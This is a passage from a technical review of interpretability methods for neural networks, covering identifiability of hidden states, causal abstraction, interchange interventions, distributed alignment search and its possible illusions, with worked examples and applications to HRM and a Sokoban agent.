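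The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the vocabulary, and swaps of small numbers often failed. The researchers also suggest that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to cite the survival of automatic tasks as evidence for the theory.

### How the tests compare

| Case | Known ground truth | Variables chosen in advance | Intervention with a predicted effect | Controls |
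|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, probes | The agent's later moves | Yes | The agent takes the longer route | Probes on the board; random directions |
| Sokoban, channels | The agent's later moves | No, found by inspection | The agent takes a different action | Equal number of path channels; probe directions |
| Subgoals | The subgoals of each task | Yes for the probes, no for the metacontroller | The network completes a new sequence | Different layers; joint training; switching at every step |
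| Grammar | The complete hierarchy | Yes | None in the main text | Earlier stages of training; sentences with a fixed structure |
| Workspace | The unspoken step in each question | Yes for the questions | The answer changes to match the new concept | The rest of the representation; random directions |

Complete ground truth makes probing much more reliable, but it can't replace an intervention. The grammar study has the most fully known hierarchy but the weakest causal evidence. In the workspace study, nobody knows the full correct computation, but researchers can predict a particular new answer for each exchange. Getting that answer by accident is much less likely than getting a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage can cause.

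Adding a direction can still mislead, because it may activate one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described. The Sokoban evidence is stronger because it also includes a removal test, in which erasing the path channels' memory does far more harm than erasing that of other channels. Removing HRM's probe directions, however, had little effect, about the same as removing random ones.

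Researchers who choose the variables in advance are less likely to see a pattern in the activations that isn't there. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled their channels by inspection, so the automatic labelling they used on four other networks is an important check. The metacontroller passed a similar test when its switches lined up with subgoals for which it had never received labels.

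## Can the high-level state be identified uniquely?

Suppose a network holds a slow quantity *s* and a fast quantity *f*. At each update, *s* shrinks to 0.95 of its previous value and *f* to 0.20 of its previous value. Neither has a unit to itself. One unit holds their sum, *a* = *s* + *f*, and the other holds their difference, *b* = *s* − *f*. Someone who records only the two units will find these rules:

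*a* ← 0.575*a* + 0.375*b*

*b* ← 0.375*a* + 0.575*b*

The update matrix is [[0.575, 0.375], [0.375, 0.575]]. It treats the two units alike, so neither looks like the slow one.

Deleting either unit changes both *s* and *f*, so an experimenter might conclude that the network doesn't separate slow from fast. For example, if *s* is 4 and *f* is 2, the units hold *s* + *f* = 6 and *s* − *f* = 2. Setting the first unit to zero changes *s* to 1 and *f* to −1, and setting the second to zero changes both to 3.

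The units' behaviour over time shows that the two quantities can be separated, though not unit by unit. The units go from 6 and 2 to 4.2 and 3.4, then to about 3.69 and 3.53, so their difference shrinks quickly and their sum shrinks slowly. The matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions along which an update shrinks the state without changing its direction. Each update multiplies the (1, 1) part of the state by 0.95 and the (1, −1) part by 0.20. Removing the (1, 1) part of the state (6, 2) leaves (2, −2), which sets *s* to 0 and keeps *f* at 2.

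This works only because the two rates differ. If both quantities halved at each update, every mixture of them would halve too, and no direction would stand out. *a* and *b* would then describe the network as well as *s* and *f* do. Distinct timescales can make a slow quantity identifiable, up to its scale, even when it is spread over every unit, but they don't show what the quantity means.

### What HRM's schedule settles

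HRM's schedule makes z_H the slow block, but it doesn't single out any direction inside z_H.

Suppose we apply the same rotation to z_H, z_L and the encoded puzzle *x*, mixing the 512 numbers for each cell. We then undo the rotation in the weights that read the states and reapply it in the weights that write them. HRM's rescaling steps don't interfere if they depend only on a state's overall size. The altered network gives the same answer to every puzzle, although the numbers in z_H are different.

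More generally, we could replace z_H with *R*(z_H), where *R* is any invertible function, without changing the network's output. Every function that reads z_H would first apply the inverse of *R*, and the function that writes z_H would apply *R* last. HRM's layers can't do this exactly for every *R*, but the more flexible the surrounding functions are, the more choices of *R* they can compensate for. We can therefore tell from the design where the high-level state is stored, but not what it contains.

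Training narrows the possibilities. The output layer has to read the answer from z_H, so the directions it reads have a role. A trained network's weights are also fixed, so its dynamics may pick out other directions, as in the two-unit example. The slowly fading oscillation that Park and Rusch found in HRM may be an example of this, at least near a solution.

A block of coordinates can keep its meaning even when the individual coordinates have none. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider representations in which each block stands for one concept and experimenters always set whole blocks. They prove that invertible changes within blocks preserve the effects of these interventions, as long as the experimenters update the correspondence between blocks and concepts. Reordering the coordinates also preserves these effects.

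Mixing blocks, by contrast, can make an intervention on one block depend on another. Suppose two blocks hold one bit each, *x*₁ and *x*₂. We replace the first with *y*₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and keep *y*₂ = *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying *y*₂ into *y*₁ instead of setting one block to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues show that every change outside their permitted class breaks at least one description that worked before, although others may still work.

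For HRM, this favors experiments that transplant all of z_H over claims about individual numbers within it. But the theorem assumes that each block corresponds to a concept, which is in doubt for z_H and z_L.

### When can hidden factors be recovered?

Researchers face the same problem when they try to recover the hidden factors behind a set of data, such as the position and colour of an object in an image. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts varies with only one factor. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about the data and the model. The theorem applies when there are two or more statistically independent factors.

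Images alone can't always identify the factors that generated them. Suppose two independent factors follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that distribution. A program could generate the same images from either pair, so we can't tell from the images which pair it used. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other, so we also can't tell which representation recovers the real factors.

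*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for structure that real data may have. So some methods may still find the right factors in practice. HRM learns from correct answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but those answers constrain only the parts of a state that affect the model's output.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity. In the two-unit example, unordered snapshots would not be enough to identify *s* and *f* if their values followed the same normal distribution, but knowing the order of the snapshots would make it possible.

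*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) considers hidden factors that an unknown invertible function turns into observations. To identify the factors uniquely, researchers must either restrict the function, for instance to linear functions, or constrain the factors' distribution. One such constraint assumes that the factors are independent of each other once the value of an observed auxiliary variable is known. This variable must affect the factors, because otherwise it gives no information about them.

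How much this recovers depends on the conditions. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes a result that recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. That would not be enough to identify the state in the two-unit example, because a linear transformation turns *s* and *f* into *a* and *b*. Khemakhem and colleagues describe stronger results that leave only trivial transformations undetermined.

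*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of observations and auxiliary values from pairs with randomised auxiliary values. The auxiliary variable can be the time or the history of the series. For HRM, it might be the segment number or the previous state. However, the independence assumption is doubtful because the digits in a Sudoku constrain one another.

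*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023), by Kong and colleagues, gives conditions under which the hidden variables in a hierarchy and the causal links between them are both identifiable. Its theory doesn't require linear relations or discrete variables, and it allows more general structures than trees. The paper's algorithm mainly serves the proof and may not suit large datasets. The theory concerns the process that generated the data, and a network trained on that data may not reproduce the same hierarchy in its states.

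### Testing a proposed algorithm

A researcher can also start with an algorithm that might explain the network and test it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares explaining a network to studying the weather or an economy, where a simpler model has to summarise a huge number of interacting variables.

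The usual test is an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the proposed algorithm predicts the new answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate it with a network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. The proposed algorithm stores the inputs in two separate variables, then combines them. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

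*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

It answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. To test whether *h*₁ stores the first input, we can do the following:

1. Run the network on the base input (0, 1), which gives *h*₁ = −0.34 and *h*₂ = 0.94.
2. Run it on the source input (1, 1), which gives *h*₁ = 0.60.
3. Put the source's *h*₁ into the base run. If *h*₁ stored the first input, both inputs would now count as true, so the algorithm predicts "true".
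4. Add up the units. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false".

The explanation fails this test only because we chose the wrong coordinates. The network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden state back, its coordinates are the original inputs. If we then exchange the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true", as predicted. All other exchanges also give the predicted answers.

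Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges that produce the predicted answer. Rodrigues and Kang transplanted whole states in HRM, but they had no algorithm that predicted a particular new answer for each exchange, so their transplants were not a test of this kind.

### Searching for the right directions

Larger networks have too many possible rotations to check by hand. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many dimensions each of its variables occupies. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates both hidden states, copies the values in the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network more likely to output the answer the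 algorithm predicts.

Researchers originally chose the number of dimensions by manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a mask that the program learns along with the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy. These representations did not break down into representations of the individual items, so the network had computed the relations themselves.

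A language model also scored 100% on a task that depended on whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But what looked like a representation of the relation turned out to contain separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score didn't show that the model had computed the relation at that point. Similarly, exchanging a part of HRM's state that held a maze's start and goal might change the route as predicted, even if the state held no route.

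### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A successful exchange can also rely on activations that play no part in normal runs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda construct a network that simply copies its input *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is:

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal in normal runs.

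Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Exchanging *h*₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. But exchanging the part of the state along (1, 1, 0), which excludes *h*₃, also gives 5, because it turns the base state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. This patch activates the second unit because the two inputs give the first unit different values, so it opens a hidden pathway of the kind Grant and colleagues describe.

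Makelov and colleagues report a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to search the feedforward part of one layer and the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) for a direction that encodes which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

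| Activations exchanged | Feedforward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that exchanging activations along one direction in the feedforward layer had a large effect, although exchanging all the layer's activations did not. Most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, nearly all the effect remained after they removed the corresponding component. HRM's layers also add their outputs to their inputs, so z_H resembles a residual stream and may be less prone to this problem.

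Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may include such directions too. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to *h*₃ in the copying network. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector changes the output only to 1.8, so by that test even the unit that carries the signal would be an illusion.

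That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length brings the output back to 5. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0). Without rescaling, both directions lose most of their effect, so the test can't distinguish them in this network either way.

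Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden state can make the misleading direction take the role of *h*₃. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the direction in the feedforward part changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of exchanges. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. If the model normally uses this direction, it also remains hard to explain why exchanging all the activations gives a different result.

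### Joining unrelated directions

The problem can also arise without a normally inactive unit. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for a nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The rule would give "the woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but an intervention using a learned linear map made it appear to. The map joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

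They also studied a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry but 18 + 11 does not, so transferring "no carry" from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably align this variable with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. Adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates was enough to produce the predicted changes.

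But when the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions had about the same effect. The two dimensions could control the answer, but they apparently weren't necessary for addition. The researchers caution that other parts of the model may have compensated. The Sokoban agent's path channels, by contrast, passed a similar removal test.

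A further check is to move the state around the plane that the map identifies and record the network's answers. In a control task, where whether the subject is singular or plural determines the verb, natural states lay in the regions that produced their usual verb forms. In the two suspect cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can combine two such directions whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along one and moving along the other reliably changes the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting DAS to rotations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

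### Maps that fit almost anything

More flexible maps make the test even easier to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
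- Every layer has states that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map can then work like a lookup table. Each state identifies the input that produced it, so the map can supply the algorithm's value for that input and choose a state that gives the required output. Like an overly powerful probe, the map could compute a maze's route itself, making it look as if the network had stored the route.

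In practice, nonlinear maps succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. When the researchers used language models with random weights and a task like the one about Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy. Linear maps came close to that only when the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This makes linear maps more informative, although the researchers have no formal justification for preferring them.

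The nonlinear map also failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. That suggests two useful controls for HRM: an untrained copy of the network and puzzles unlike those used to fit the map. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a map that works on new inputs is much harder to find.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass even without complicated maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can calculate this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate variables.

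The researchers first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits, and the units in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

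Some of these explanations may differ only in location. If a network computes the same variable twice, two explanations could each identify a real copy. But the two algorithms use different variables, and the tests could not distinguish between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the map between a given network and algorithm is generally not unique.

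As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A network that has to compute more with the same units may allow fewer explanations, which is one reason to study an HRM trained on several kinds of puzzle.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. They interpret the dispute over DAS partly as a difference in goals. Wu and colleagues value its ability to predict and control outputs, while Makelov and colleagues want to know how the network normally works.

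The choice of explanation matters when the alternatives predict different behaviour. In the maze solver, for example, a stored route and a table of distances would lead to different moves if the starting point changed.
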